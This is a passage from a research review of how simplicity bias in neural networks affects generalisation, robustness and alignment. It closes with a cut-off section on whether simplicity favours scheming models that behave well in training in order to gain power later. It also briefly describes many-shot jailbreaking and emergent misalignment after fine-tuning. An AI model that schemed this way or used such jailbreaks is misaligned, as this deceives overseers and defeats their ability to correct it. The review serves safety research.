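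Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the stronger claim that aligning an AI system, or getting it to try to do what people want, requires understanding how data shape its internal structure and generalisation. Most current alignment methods change the data a model learns from, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or rewarding answers that people prefer. The researchers compare this to industrial chemistry, except that developers can control the data and predict the loss without knowing in advance what properties the model will have. They conclude that nobody currently has good reason to be confident about aligning advanced systems.

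Researchers who study simplicity bias directly are mostly more cautious. Marty and colleagues present their description-length theory as a quantitative way to predict failures of generalisation, but only when data are limited. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give safety as one reason to want such a theory, since governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. They want the theory to provide tools for designing datasets and to give safety work a firm foundation. These are goals, and they acknowledge that theory plays little role in everyday practice today.

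### What the data leave open

The first premise has the best support. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* adds a finding called mode connectivity to the evidence from D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers. When researchers train the same network twice from different starting points, they can usually find a curved path through parameter space between the two solutions along which the training loss stays close to zero. The networks along the path disagree on test inputs, so the training data permit a continuous range of solutions that compute different functions.

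Modern language models are also still brittle on data that differ from their training data, according to Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They divide a distribution shift into a part that developers can observe and a part they cannot. For example, a model that grades essays might be moved to a school where students write on different topics and for different reasons. Developers can easily check the topics, but the text may not reveal the reasons. Standard corrections deal only with the observable part, so Lin and colleagues calculate how bad performance could get for a given strength of the hidden variables.

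Their method matters for the argument because it offers some reliability without a theory of inductive bias. A developer who knows the worst case can decide not to use a model, even without knowing which function it learned. But the bound depends on an assumption about how strong the hidden variables are and does not show how to train a better model.

The second premise is true almost by definition, and it is informative only once someone describes the bias. Even a full description would usually give only probabilities, because the outcome depends partly on the random seed. A developer might learn that 30% of training runs produce a model that relies on a shortcut, but not whether a particular run did.

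### How much of the bias is simplicity

Mingard and colleagues separate two questions that people often confuse. The first is why networks with far more parameters than training examples generalise at all. The second is how to improve a network that already generalises reasonably well, for instance by changing its architecture, training settings or data augmentation. They use their evidence for simplicity bias to address the first question and explicitly leave the second aside.

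Reliability mostly depends on the second question. A developer usually has to choose among networks that all do well on ordinary test data, and all probably have a simplicity bias. The copies of BERT described earlier differed only in their random seeds, yet some failed far more often than others on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. A bias they all share can't explain that difference. Simplicity bias could therefore explain most of why networks work but little of why one network fails where another succeeds.

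Mingard and colleagues reply that answering the first question should help researchers frame the second. Once researchers know how strongly networks favour simple functions, they can look for further biases, some of which may be unrelated to simplicity. This is reasonable, but it means simplicity bias is only a starting point for a theory of reliability, most of which has yet to be developed.

Wilson raises another challenge in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that generalisation in neural networks needs no special theory. His main example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power. The model generalises well when the data lie on a simple curve, using mostly low powers, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly by using the high powers. This combination seemed puzzling in the random-label experiment, but here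 it occurs in a model with no layers or neurons.

Wilson adds that a decades-old kind of bound already describes this behaviour. For error rates, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ and has the form

error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained model in bits. The size of a compressed file containing the model gives an upper limit on K, after a small correction. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 500 bits has an error at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. At 5,000 bits the margin is about 19 points, and at 50,000 bits it is about 59 points, which is nearly useless. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. Wilson cites a bound of this family which guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions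 of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Other researchers have extended such bounds to language models with billions of parameters.

This does not contradict the third premise. Wilson thinks that neural networks, and large transformers in particular, strongly prefer solutions that compress well, but he denies that this preference is unique to them. However, the bound assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, which is a problem for the argument about reliability. If two bird classifiers make equally few training errors, the bound gives a better guarantee for the one that compresses to a smaller file, even if that one relies on the background. The theory that best explains ordinary generalisation therefore can't be used to detect the failures that matter here.

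Wilson also lists what remains unexplained, including how networks learn useful features so efficiently, why transformers can learn so many kinds of task from examples in a prompt, and how scale changes the bias. These factors may affect what a chatbot does in an unfamiliar situation more than simplicity does. Simon and colleagues go further and treat it as an open question whether networks minimise any single measure of complexity. Researchers have characterised the bias precisely only in special settings, and the candidate measures still include program length, circuit size and the size of the weights.

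### Measuring the bias on large models

Most of the evidence for the fourth premise comes from small networks, which may be a poor guide to large ones. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) followed language models with 1 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters through pretraining. It measured how much information a model's internal representations carry about the input and how much they carry about the output the model has to predict. In the theory it tests, training first increases the information about the output and then discards unneeded information about the input. Most of pretraining looked like the second phase, a slow compression. But the 1-billion-parameter model behaved markedly differently, and the study suggests that a model may need to reach a certain size before it can compress its data well.

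This is one of the largest-scale measurements of anything like simplicity in a neural network, and it shows that the fourth premise is not hopeless. But it measures how much of the input a model retains on average, not whether the model's function is simple, and a model that retains very little about a photograph could still retain the wrong part.

Researchers also disagree about how the bias changes as models grow. According to Wilson, a trained network with more parameters can often be stored in less memory than one with fewer, and larger language models generate simpler sequences. But Wurgaft and colleagues found signs of a weaker preference for simplicity in wider transformers. The two results come from different measures and tasks, so both could be right. Until someone reconciles them, developers can't safely predict the strength of the bias in a large model from measurements of a small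 one.

Developers also need to compare versions of the same model on the same task, which is difficult. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* explains that older measures require carefully controlled datasets. Measures based on a network's sensitivity to its inputs are easier to apply, but researchers typically use them to compare models on different tasks.

The best reply to the objection about scale is that some theoretical results have already carried over from small models to large ones. Simon and colleagues describe work on how the learning rate, the size of each training step, should change as networks get wider. When a network is set up in the usual way, the best learning rate falls as width grows. Theorists found a way of scaling the parameters and updates that keeps it almost constant, so developers can find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse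 it on a large one. This success came on an easier problem than predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, because developers can check the learning rate at full scale by looking at the loss, whereas they can't check a prediction about unfamiliar inputs until someone has collected those inputs.

### Foreseeing failures

The fifth premise covers several uses of understanding the bias, which need different evidence. To show that it helps them foresee failures, researchers would have to predict a failure and the conditions that cause it before testing, and then find that failure in a large model. The prediction would also have to be more accurate than an experienced developer's guess.

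Marty and colleagues did something like this when they predicted the dataset sizes at which networks switch features, but only for small networks and coloured digits. For language models, UK AISI describes most current explanations of failure as stories researchers tell afterwards. One of its examples is the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" fails on questions that require "B is A". Another is many-shot jailbreaking, where a user fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests until the model complies too. The explanation that the model "latched onto a brittle shortcut" fits both cases, but it would also have fitted many failures that never happened. UK AISI therefore asks for the simplest artificial settings in which such a failure is the most likely outcome of training.

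Researchers have had some success in predicting behaviour by other means. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied language models that behave badly on unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. Some questions draw much worse answers than others, and the models' internal activity on each question before fine-tuning could predict how badly they would answer it afterwards. This method relies on looking inside a particular model and does not use any measure of simplicity. No one seems to have used simplicity bias to make a comparable prediction for a large model.

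### Choosing training data

For the theory to improve reliability through data collection, a developer would have to be able to use it to choose which examples to collect, or how many, and the resulting model would have to do better after a distribution shift than one trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The description-length account of Marty and colleagues supports using more diverse data against a simple shortcut and less data against a complex but unreliable feature. But a developer has to know which situation applies to use this advice.

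There is similar evidence for transformers. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) summarises work by Kawata and colleagues on two ways a transformer can retrieve information from earlier in its input. It can match content, which works on new inputs, or rely on the information's position, which fails when the position changes. Training data with little diversity favoured the positional shortcut, diverse data favoured matching by content, and a single number calculated from the data predicted a sharp switch between them. Developers could use a rule like this if someone found an equivalent for natural text.

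Results on safety training show how easily such a rule could go wrong. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) fine-tuned models until they were misaligned and then tried to reverse the damage. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to be enough, but much of this effect came from the lengths of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Length is easy to detect, so simplicity bias is a plausible explanation, but testing it would require varying how easy the feature is to detect. For now, the result is mainly a warning, because a developer who selected examples only by their meaning would have misjudged how well the repair worked.

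### Choosing the architecture and optimiser

Understanding simplicity bias could help a developer predict, before an expensive training run, which of two designs will generalise better to unfamiliar inputs. For example, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical comparison of ordinary chain-of-thought models, which write out intermediate steps and can read all of them, and recursive models, which solve each subtask in a separate context. On inputs like the training data, the recursive design has little advantage. On other inputs, the ordinary model can fail because it has learned to use text from outside the current subtask. It can represent the correct rule, but simplicity bias leads it to this shortcut. The recursive model can't learn the shortcut because it has no access to the surrounding text.

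This is one of the few cases in which a diagnosis involving simplicity bias comes with a remedy. But the remedy removes the information the shortcut depends on, so it would work regardless of why the model learned the shortcut. The designer also has to know which information each subtask doesn't need, which is easy to decide for long multiplication and much harder for a conversation.

The evidence is divided on how much the choice of optimiser matters. Wilson argues that networks can generalise well without an optimiser's biases, because researchers have found networks that generalise competitively by drawing random parameters until the loss was low enough. If he is right, changing the optimiser may do little for ordinary accuracy, but it can still affect other behaviour. In small experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues, models trained with two different optimisers fitted the same data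 perfectly but gave different answers on most unseen pairings. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether different learning schedules could get a language model to learn a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. None of the runs did clearly better at a similar or lower training loss.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent. Ordinary optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which solution they will reach. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict. The researchers plan to test it at a meaningful scale and see whether it can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This assumes that aligned solutions are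 more complex, which other researchers dispute. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the programme awarded over £27 million in its first round, but UK AISI is unlikely to run a similar round in 2026.

### Watching a complexity measure during training

UK AISI hopes developers will be able to forecast harmful tendencies early enough to intervene before any harm occurs and before paying for the rest of the training run. This would require a measure that changes before the behaviour does and raises few false alarms, in runs whose outcome nobody knew beforehand.

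Researchers can already track some measures in large models. Urdshals and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and *Learning is Forgetting* applied its own measure to models of up to 32 billion. But they compared these measures with compressibility and theories of compression, and no one appears to have shown that either measure provides warning of dishonest or harmful behaviour. UK AISI's remaining questions are basic ones, such as which variables distinguish good training runs from bad ones, whether developers can track them without too much computation, and whether one well-timed intervention is enough or training needs constant correction.

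In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own actions. Those actions also affect which situations it encounters, so its training data change as it learns. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues single this out as a challenge for any theory that links data to generalisation. The coefficient and description length both compare solutions on a fixed source of data, so in reinforcement learning a change in either could reflect a change in the model, its data, or both.

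### Honesty may be out of reach of these measures

Some researchers doubt that inductive bias, as the literature describes it, has much to do with traits such as honesty or scheming. The measured biases concern frequencies, thresholds or the number of tokens in a pattern, whereas honesty concerns how a system behaves across many situations. Suppose two versions of an assistant give identical answers in training, but later one tells users unwelcome truths and the other flatters them. A developer could estimate the effective degree or the local learning coefficient of each version, and the estimates might differ, but the developer could not tell from them which version was honest.

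Simon and colleagues accept much of this. They propose that people will need to study networks at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. The theory of training is the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network, is the biology. The study of a model's goals and personality belongs to the psychology. On this view, a theory of simplicity bias would support safety indirectly, by explaining why certain internal mechanisms form and when the methods for finding them can be trusted.

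The reply is plausible, because everything a network does must come from its parameters. But it adds steps to the argument, which now has to connect simplicity to mechanisms and mechanisms to honesty. A complexity measure might still be useful as an alarm, since a sudden change could show developers when to examine a model more closely, even if it could not show what had changed.

### Trial and error, and the limits of theory

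Developers reached today's capabilities with very little understanding of why networks generalise. The same testing and fixing might keep future systems aligned, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam power to argue that safety can come to require theory. Early engines came from practical tinkering. As engineers raised pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, governments investigated, and a deeper theory of heat became necessary for safety. They draw the same lesson from nuclear reactors and expect advanced AI to push the world far from the conditions in its training data.

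The comparison gives a good reason to want some theory, but it doesn't show that simplicity bias will be part of that theory. It also suggests that trial and error is enough when failures are visible, survivable and similar to past failures. Many of the shortcuts in this literature meet those conditions. Once someone suspects that a bird classifier relies on the background, a few photographs of ducks on grass will show whether it does. Theory would be most valuable for failures that no one has thought to test for, and existing methods are weakest on those because they need a list of candidate features.

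The opposite worry is that the necessary understanding is unattainable, so effort would be better spent on policy and on safeguards around deployed systems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond that researchers have already used fairly simple tools to find interpretable structure inside large language models, and that larger models might even be easier to interpret. But they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. This concession weakens their own claim, that alignment requires deep understanding, more than it weakens the five-premise argument, because a developer who can predict one kind of failure has a more reliable system even without understanding most of the network.

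Simon and colleagues also consider whether AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Their most persuasive answer is that people who oversee AI will still need an explanation they can understand, unless they are willing to let AI systems supervise themselves.

### Where the doubt lies

The first premise is well established, and the second is little more than a definition. The third is well supported as an explanation of why networks generalise at all, but much less so as an explanation of why one network fails after a distribution shift and another does not. The most serious doubts concern the last two premises. Researchers can compute complexity measures on models with billions of parameters, but they have not shown that the results predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They have successfully predicted which features a network will use only in small networks whose features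 they designed themselves. A correct prediction about a large model, published before anyone ran the test, would strengthen the argument more than further evidence that networks prefer simple functions.

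## Methods that weaken or strengthen the bias

If understanding simplicity bias lets developers steer a network, deliberately changing the bias should change the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have tested this by weakening the bias, strengthening it and fitting it to a task, and each approach has improved accuracy after some distribution shift. Opposite changes can both help because weakening the bias should work when the shortcut is simpler than the robust feature, while strengthening it should work when the unreliable features are the complex ones.

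### Training a set of models to differ

Averaging independently trained networks does not weaken the bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* suggests that when averaging improves accuracy, it does so by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, not because any network learns a complex one. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, therefore added a penalty that pushes the networks in a set to differ from one another.

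The penalty compares the models' input gradients. A model's input gradient records how much its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so it shows which parts the model relies on. For two models g₁ and g₂, the similarity at a training example h is

δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. All the models train at the same time, and gradient descent minimises

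the sum of the models' ordinary losses + λ × the sum of δ(h) over all pairs of models and all training examples

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A model that outputs a times its first input plus b times its second shows the effect. Its input gradient is (a, b), and any a and b that sum to 2 fit the single training example. Two copies with parameters (1, 1) have a similarity of 2. Copies with parameters (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit equally well but have a similarity of 0, so their penalty is lower. On the new input (1, 0), they output 2 and 0. The models still agree on the training data but disagree increasingly as inputs move away from it. Pushing the models' weights apart would not guarantee such disagreement, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

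Teney and colleagues expect the penalty to produce more complex models because ordinary training already finds the simplest one, and any different model must be more complex. Training the models together mattered, because when the researchers trained them one after another, each new model just switched to another pixel of the same handwritten digit.

The main test used images made of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Each picture predicted the yes/no label in training, but only one did in each of the four test sets. For each test, the table shows the accuracy of whichever model in a set did best, so different columns usually refer to different models.

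| Models trained | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 without the penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The models trained without the penalty all relied on the digit, whatever their random seed. With the penalty, some models learned each of the other pictures, and the best came fairly close to the limit in the last row.

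The gains on natural images were much smaller. One task was to recognise activities such as climbing when the setting changed, for example from rock to ice. The penalty raised the average accuracy of 64 models from 62.0% to 64.4%, and the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed to counter gradient starvation did almost as well here. Its best model reached 67.0%, even though this penalty had left networks at chance on everything but the digit in the four-picture test. On a second benchmark, models trained on three visual styles, such as photographs and cartoons, had to recognise objects in a fourth. The best model's accuracy, averaged over the four styles, rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

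Teney and colleagues picked these best models by their accuracy on the test data, so the figures are upper limits that a developer could reach only with perfect selection. To check that the result was more than luck, they took the model that did best on paintings and used it to detect horses and people in a different collection of photographs. It scored 79.7, compared with 74.6 for a model chosen the same way from an ordinary set of models, where guessing would score 50.

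### Penalising agreement with a simple model

A later method trains only two models and doesn't need to select among many. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, assume that shortcuts are simple features that predict the label reasonably well. If so, a model too weak to learn the robust feature will mostly learn the shortcut, and a stronger model can then learn to avoid relying on what the weak one learned.

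The assumption was tested on two familiar datasets. On Colored MNIST, a linear model told the colours apart perfectly but got only 86.6% of digits right, compared with 96.7% for a standard network. On Waterbirds, a small convolutional network recognised 78.4% of backgrounds but only 60.4% of birds cut out of their backgrounds, compared with 96.2% for the standard network. When the linear model was trained on the actual Colored MNIST task, it got 10.7% of test images right, almost exactly the share of test images whose colour matched the label.

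The algorithm, called CMID, has two stages:

1. Train a simple model S on the task in the usual way.
2. Train the final model M to minimise its ordinary loss + λ × I(M; S | Y).

The second term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much S's prediction helps to predict M's once the label Y is known. Suppose 95% of waterbirds appear over water and S uses only the background. If M copies S, then S's prediction determines M's among the waterbirds, and the information is about 0.29 bits per image. If M recognises every waterbird, its prediction doesn't vary among them and the information is zero. Conditioning on the label is necessary because any two good classifiers agree on most images, so a penalty on all agreement would also penalise correct predictions. A network that had memorised the exceptions would also score close to zero on the training images, so the penalty presumably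 has to act before that happens.

The choice of simple model affects the result. The researchers tried four simple models on Waterbirds, and the small convolutional network worked best. A linear model was too weak to recognise the background, while large networks also learned something about the birds, so M was penalised for using the robust feature too. Even with the large networks, accuracy on the worst group was higher than with standard training.

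Vasudeva and colleagues report improvements across ten datasets of images, text and tables, and prove that the penalty reduces reliance on the shortcut in a simplified setting. Their method did little for the worst-performing group in the celebrity photographs. It relies on the shortcut being simpler than the intended feature, but hair colour and gender were about equally complex. Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty had helped the same group a great deal, which suggests that the network's failure there did not depend on the shortcut being simpler.

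*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* builds on evidence that a network's earlier layers learn complex features but its final layer relies mainly on the simplest ones. According to the paper, the bias amplifies simple features without completely preventing the network from learning others. If so, some failures could be repaired without retraining the whole network. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, a more recent workshop paper, proposes three further techniques, one of which penalises correlations between neurons to make them learn different features.

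### Learning the activation function

Weakening the bias everywhere would be a mistake if some tasks need it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* lets the data decide by learning a new activation function for each task. The function is a line with many bends, defined by its height at about 50 points between −5 and 5, so it can be smooth, jagged or wavy. Two nested loops find the heights:

1. Start a network with new random weights, split the data at random into a training part and a held-out part, and train the network while keeping the activation function fixed.
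2. Measure the loss on the held-out part and adjust the activation function to reduce it.
3. Repeat with new weights and a new split, so that the function does not become specialised to one network.

Afterwards, the activation function stays fixed, and researchers can train ordinary networks with it and compare them with ReLU networks. The procedure rewards accuracy on held-out data and does not explicitly reward simplicity. The researchers measured complexity only at the end, using path variation, to see whether better accuracy came with simpler or more complex functions.

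For classifying small images, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version, very close to the widely used GeLU. When it started from zero, it found wave-like functions that worked equally well. ReLU seems close to the best choice for image classification, probably because researchers spent years refining their designs on such tasks.

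The results changed when the same networks had to output the class as a number, for example 7 for a handwritten 7, instead of choosing among ten classes. The table shows accuracy after rounding each output to the nearest class.

| Images | ReLU | Learned for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Clothing | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| House numbers | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 16.1% | 22.6% |

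More complex networks were more accurate when the task was to predict a number, but not on ordinary classification. Predicting a number may require more abrupt changes in the output, which ReLU networks tend to avoid.

Tabular data poses a similar difficulty, because a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, a standard method that splits data at thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and giving each column its own learned function worked best, sometimes beating the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU did quite well on some where a simple function was best.

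The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks of the kind used to study grokking. A single activation function, learned from all the tasks together, averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. For addition modulo 27, a network with a learned function found the general rule about ten times faster. Some of the networks with learned functions later lost accuracy on unseen questions as training continued, unlike the ReLU networks that found the rule. The researchers could not explain the difference.

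The researchers needed extra information to shift a network's reliance between the two halves of the joined images. They learned the function that favoured photographs by using held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Even then, networks went back to relying mainly on the digit if they were trained for long enough.

A function that suits one task can also reduce accuracy on another. The one learned for house numbers lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 61.0%. All the experiments used small, fully connected networks, and the nested loops require too much computation for large models. The study is good evidence that the best strength of the bias depends on the task, but it gives developers no way to know that strength without trying it.

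### Penalising complexity

Zhang and colleagues went in the opposite direction and used effective degree, their measure of how much a network's output bends between two inputs, as a penalty during training:

loss = task loss + λ × effective degree

The penalty is computed on pairs of inputs from each batch. When the network is a classifier, the correct labels replace its outputs at both ends of each path, because a penalty on its own outputs would make it harder for the network to stop giving nearly the same answer for every input early in training.

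The version that needs less compute uses half as many pairs as examples and adds two points per pair, so the network processes twice as many inputs. A pass through CIFAR-10 took 9.75 seconds instead of 6.14, and a training step for CLIP took about 0.90 seconds instead of 0.44.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on a wide range of tasks:

| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
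| Small image transformer, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Larger image transformer, ImageNet | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| The same, with a stronger training recipe | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| CLIP (larger version), ordinary ImageNet photographs | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| CLIP (larger version), average of five shifted collections | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| BERT, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| BERT, judging whether two sentences mean the same | 86.7% | 87.7% |

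On CIFAR-10, the penalty also beat mixup (88.8%) and sharpness-aware minimisation (87.9%). The researchers tuned the penalty's settings on that dataset, so this is probably the most favourable comparison. For the other tasks, they kept most of those settings and tuned mainly λ. The gains on text are no larger than the typical variation between random seeds, and a third text task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, showed almost no gain. When the researchers used random pixels instead of real images as the endpoints of the paths on CIFAR-10, the benefit disappeared, so the penalty seems to work by simplifying the network's behaviour near real data.

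The CLIP results are the most relevant to reliability. Accuracy rose on all five datasets with shifted distributions, and the largest gain was on deliberately difficult photographs, from 36.6% to 39.8%. The advantage remained when the researchers blended the fine-tuned parameters with CLIP's original ones, a common way to preserve accuracy on unusual images.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train game-playing agents on 500 levels of each of four video games, then tested them on new levels. Agents trained with the penalty ended with higher scores in three games and learned faster in the fourth. The penalty applied only to the part of the agent that chooses actions, not to the part that estimates future reward, whose output needs to change sharply near dangers such as cliffs.

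As the theory predicts, the penalty did not help on the joined images of digits and vehicles. Accuracy with shuffled digits was 48.1% without the penalty and 48.0% with it, so both networks ignored the vehicles. This small experiment shows that the benefit seen in the CLIP results depends on which feature is simple, and that simpler networks are not more robust in general.

Glowacki's symmetry penalty for particle collision data encourages simplicity by adding knowledge about the task. He chose a penalty instead of a strict rule because detectors distort the data and break the symmetry slightly. Accuracy on the kinds of particle seen in training was about the same with and without the penalty (94.0% and 94.2%), but the network trained with the penalty was more robust to noise added to the particles' momentum. A smaller network also learned to imitate the penalized network faster and more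 closely than the unpenalized one, which supports the claim that the penalized network's function was simpler.

On a kind of particle very unlike those in training, the network's score for ranking the two classes was 0.42 without the penalty and 0.53 with it. Guessing gives 0.5, so the penalty raised performance from below chance to slightly above it. The study used only three training runs per version, and one network of each version for the tests of noise and imitation.

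### Distribution shifts and deliberate attacks

Reliability can mean accuracy after a distribution shift or resistance to adversarial attacks, and the two can require different strengths of the bias. The table gives accuracies from *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Smoother activation functions mean a stronger bias.

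| Activation function | Ordinary test images | Newly collected images | Corrupted images | Gradient-based attack | Pixel-rearranging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 96.0% | 90.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Slightly smoothed | 96.2% | 90.9% | 79.5% | 40.7% | 17.8% |
| Smoother | 96.4% | 91.4% | 81.3% | 28.1% | 12.8% |
| Smoothest | 96.7% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 26.6% | 3.6% |

Replacing ReLU with the smoothest activation function raised accuracy by about two points on newly collected images but lowered it by almost fifteen under the gradient-based attack, in which the attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's loss. On corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, a function between these two extremes worked best. Because no single setting was best on every test, a developer has to decide which kind of reliability matters most for the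 system.

The result fits the earlier argument that a network relying on few features is easier to fool. Smoother functions might also give the attacker more useful gradients, but that can't explain the fall in the last column, because the pixel-rearranging attack uses only the network's scores. An image transformer showed a similar pattern under the gradient-based attack, with accuracy falling from 32.5% with the weakest bias to 17.3% with the strongest.

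There were exceptions. Slight smoothing raised the ResNet-101 version's accuracy under the gradient-based attack from 33.9% to 35.5%. The transformer resisted the pixel-rearranging attack best at its original setting. In a separate test on wildlife-camera photographs, which have more fine detail than CIFAR-10 images, the ResNets did best with only slight smoothing and the transformer with a bias weaker than its original one. These results came from one model family and modest shifts, and accuracy on ordinary images rose along with accuracy on the new ones. They are better evidence of a trade-off between particular tests than of a general law.

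An attack designed on one model can also work on another. When the researchers designed an attack on a ResNet-50 with a stronger bias, it reduced the accuracy of an unmodified ResNet-101 to 53.5%, compared with 55.3% for an attack designed on an ordinary ResNet-50. Images that fool a network with a stronger bias may therefore fool other networks slightly more often.

### What training examples cannot decide

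A developer who can steer the bias still needs to know which way to steer it. Teney and colleagues argue that ordinary training examples cannot show this, however many there are. In their activity-recognition dataset, the setting and the person's appearance both predict the label. The same photographs and labels could have come from a project to recognise places instead of activities, so they don't show which feature the developer wants.

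Holding back some of the training data for testing doesn't solve the problem of shortcuts, because a model that relies on a shortcut may even do better on the held-out data than one that relies on the robust feature. If birds in the training photographs almost always appear against blue sky, detecting blue can be more accurate than recognising a bird's outline when branches partly hide it. A developer who picked the model with the highest test accuracy would then pick the one that relies on the shortcut.

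The missing information can take several forms:

- a small set of labelled examples from the new conditions
- pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature that should matter
- an expert's judgment of which parts of the input a model relies on

Many other methods require extra information about every training example, such as which environment it came from. Training a varied set of models requires this information only when choosing among them, so a small amount may be enough. But the set may not contain a good model. Each model may mix robust features with shortcuts if there are too few models, or learn only part of the robust feature if there are too many. Teney and colleagues have no guarantee that any particular number will work.

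CMID avoids the choice by assuming that simple, predictive features are unreliable, whereas the penalty on effective degree favours simplicity. Each assumption holds on some datasets and fails on others, and the training data cannot show which one applies. A varied set of models could still help, because disagreement on an input would show that the training data left the answer open and that a person should check that input.

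### Keeping several hypotheses during use

In test-time adaptation, a trained model continues to adapt using the new, unlabeled inputs it receives. A common approach adjusts a few parameters to make the model more confident about these inputs. However, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since a model can become more confident in wrong predictions. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, adapted the same classifier to blurred photographs five times, changing only the random seed. The five runs ended with almost identical confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

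Their remedy is to keep several adapted versions of the network at once. The versions differ only in their normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Each version adapts with different settings, and an added term penalises similarity between them. One form of this term reuses the penalty on similar input gradients, and the researchers found that it stabilised adaptation most. The system then combines the versions' predictions instead of choosing one.

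This improved accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points when the new inputs contained several kinds of corruption, by 2 to 3 points when images arrived one at a time, and by 1 to 2.5 points when the mix of classes changed. Much of the benefit may come from averaging, since keeping several versions of an image transformer without the added term already gained 2.2 points over the best earlier method when images arrived one at a time.

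The new inputs give some outside information about the conditions the model now faces, but without labels they do not show which feature is robust. Shamsi and colleagues pool all the versions instead of choosing one, which works well when the versions make different mistakes. If most versions still rely on the same shortcut, the pooled answer will too. In Teney and colleagues' test on unfamiliar visual styles, combining all 64 models gave an average accuracy of 82.5%. The best single model reached 84.2%, but finding it required labelled examples in the new style.

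## Whether simplicity favours aligned or deceptive goals

Ordinary training examples cannot show a developer which feature a model should rely on, and they may also leave open what goal the model learns. In this debate, a model's goal is an outcome that it reliably chooses its actions to bring about. An AI system that behaves well throughout training may have the goal its developers intended, or it may have a different goal and behave well only because this helps it pursue that goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. Many writers call this deceptive alignment.

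Carlsmith puts the probability of getting a schemer at about 25% if developers use ordinary training methods and the system has goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, suggest 0.1% or less. Much of the disagreement is about inductive bias, because a schemer and an aligned model can give identical answers in training.

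### The argument from simple goals

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave the best-known version of the argument that simplicity favours schemers. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), he measures a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm its weights implement. He splits that code into three parts:

length of the code = world model + search procedure + goal

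The world model is what the system knows about how things work, and the search procedure finds actions that achieve the goal. Any model that does well in difficult training needs both, so Hubinger assumes they are about equally long in every candidate. Only the goal differs:

- An internally aligned model contains the intended goal itself, so the code has to spell that goal out in full.
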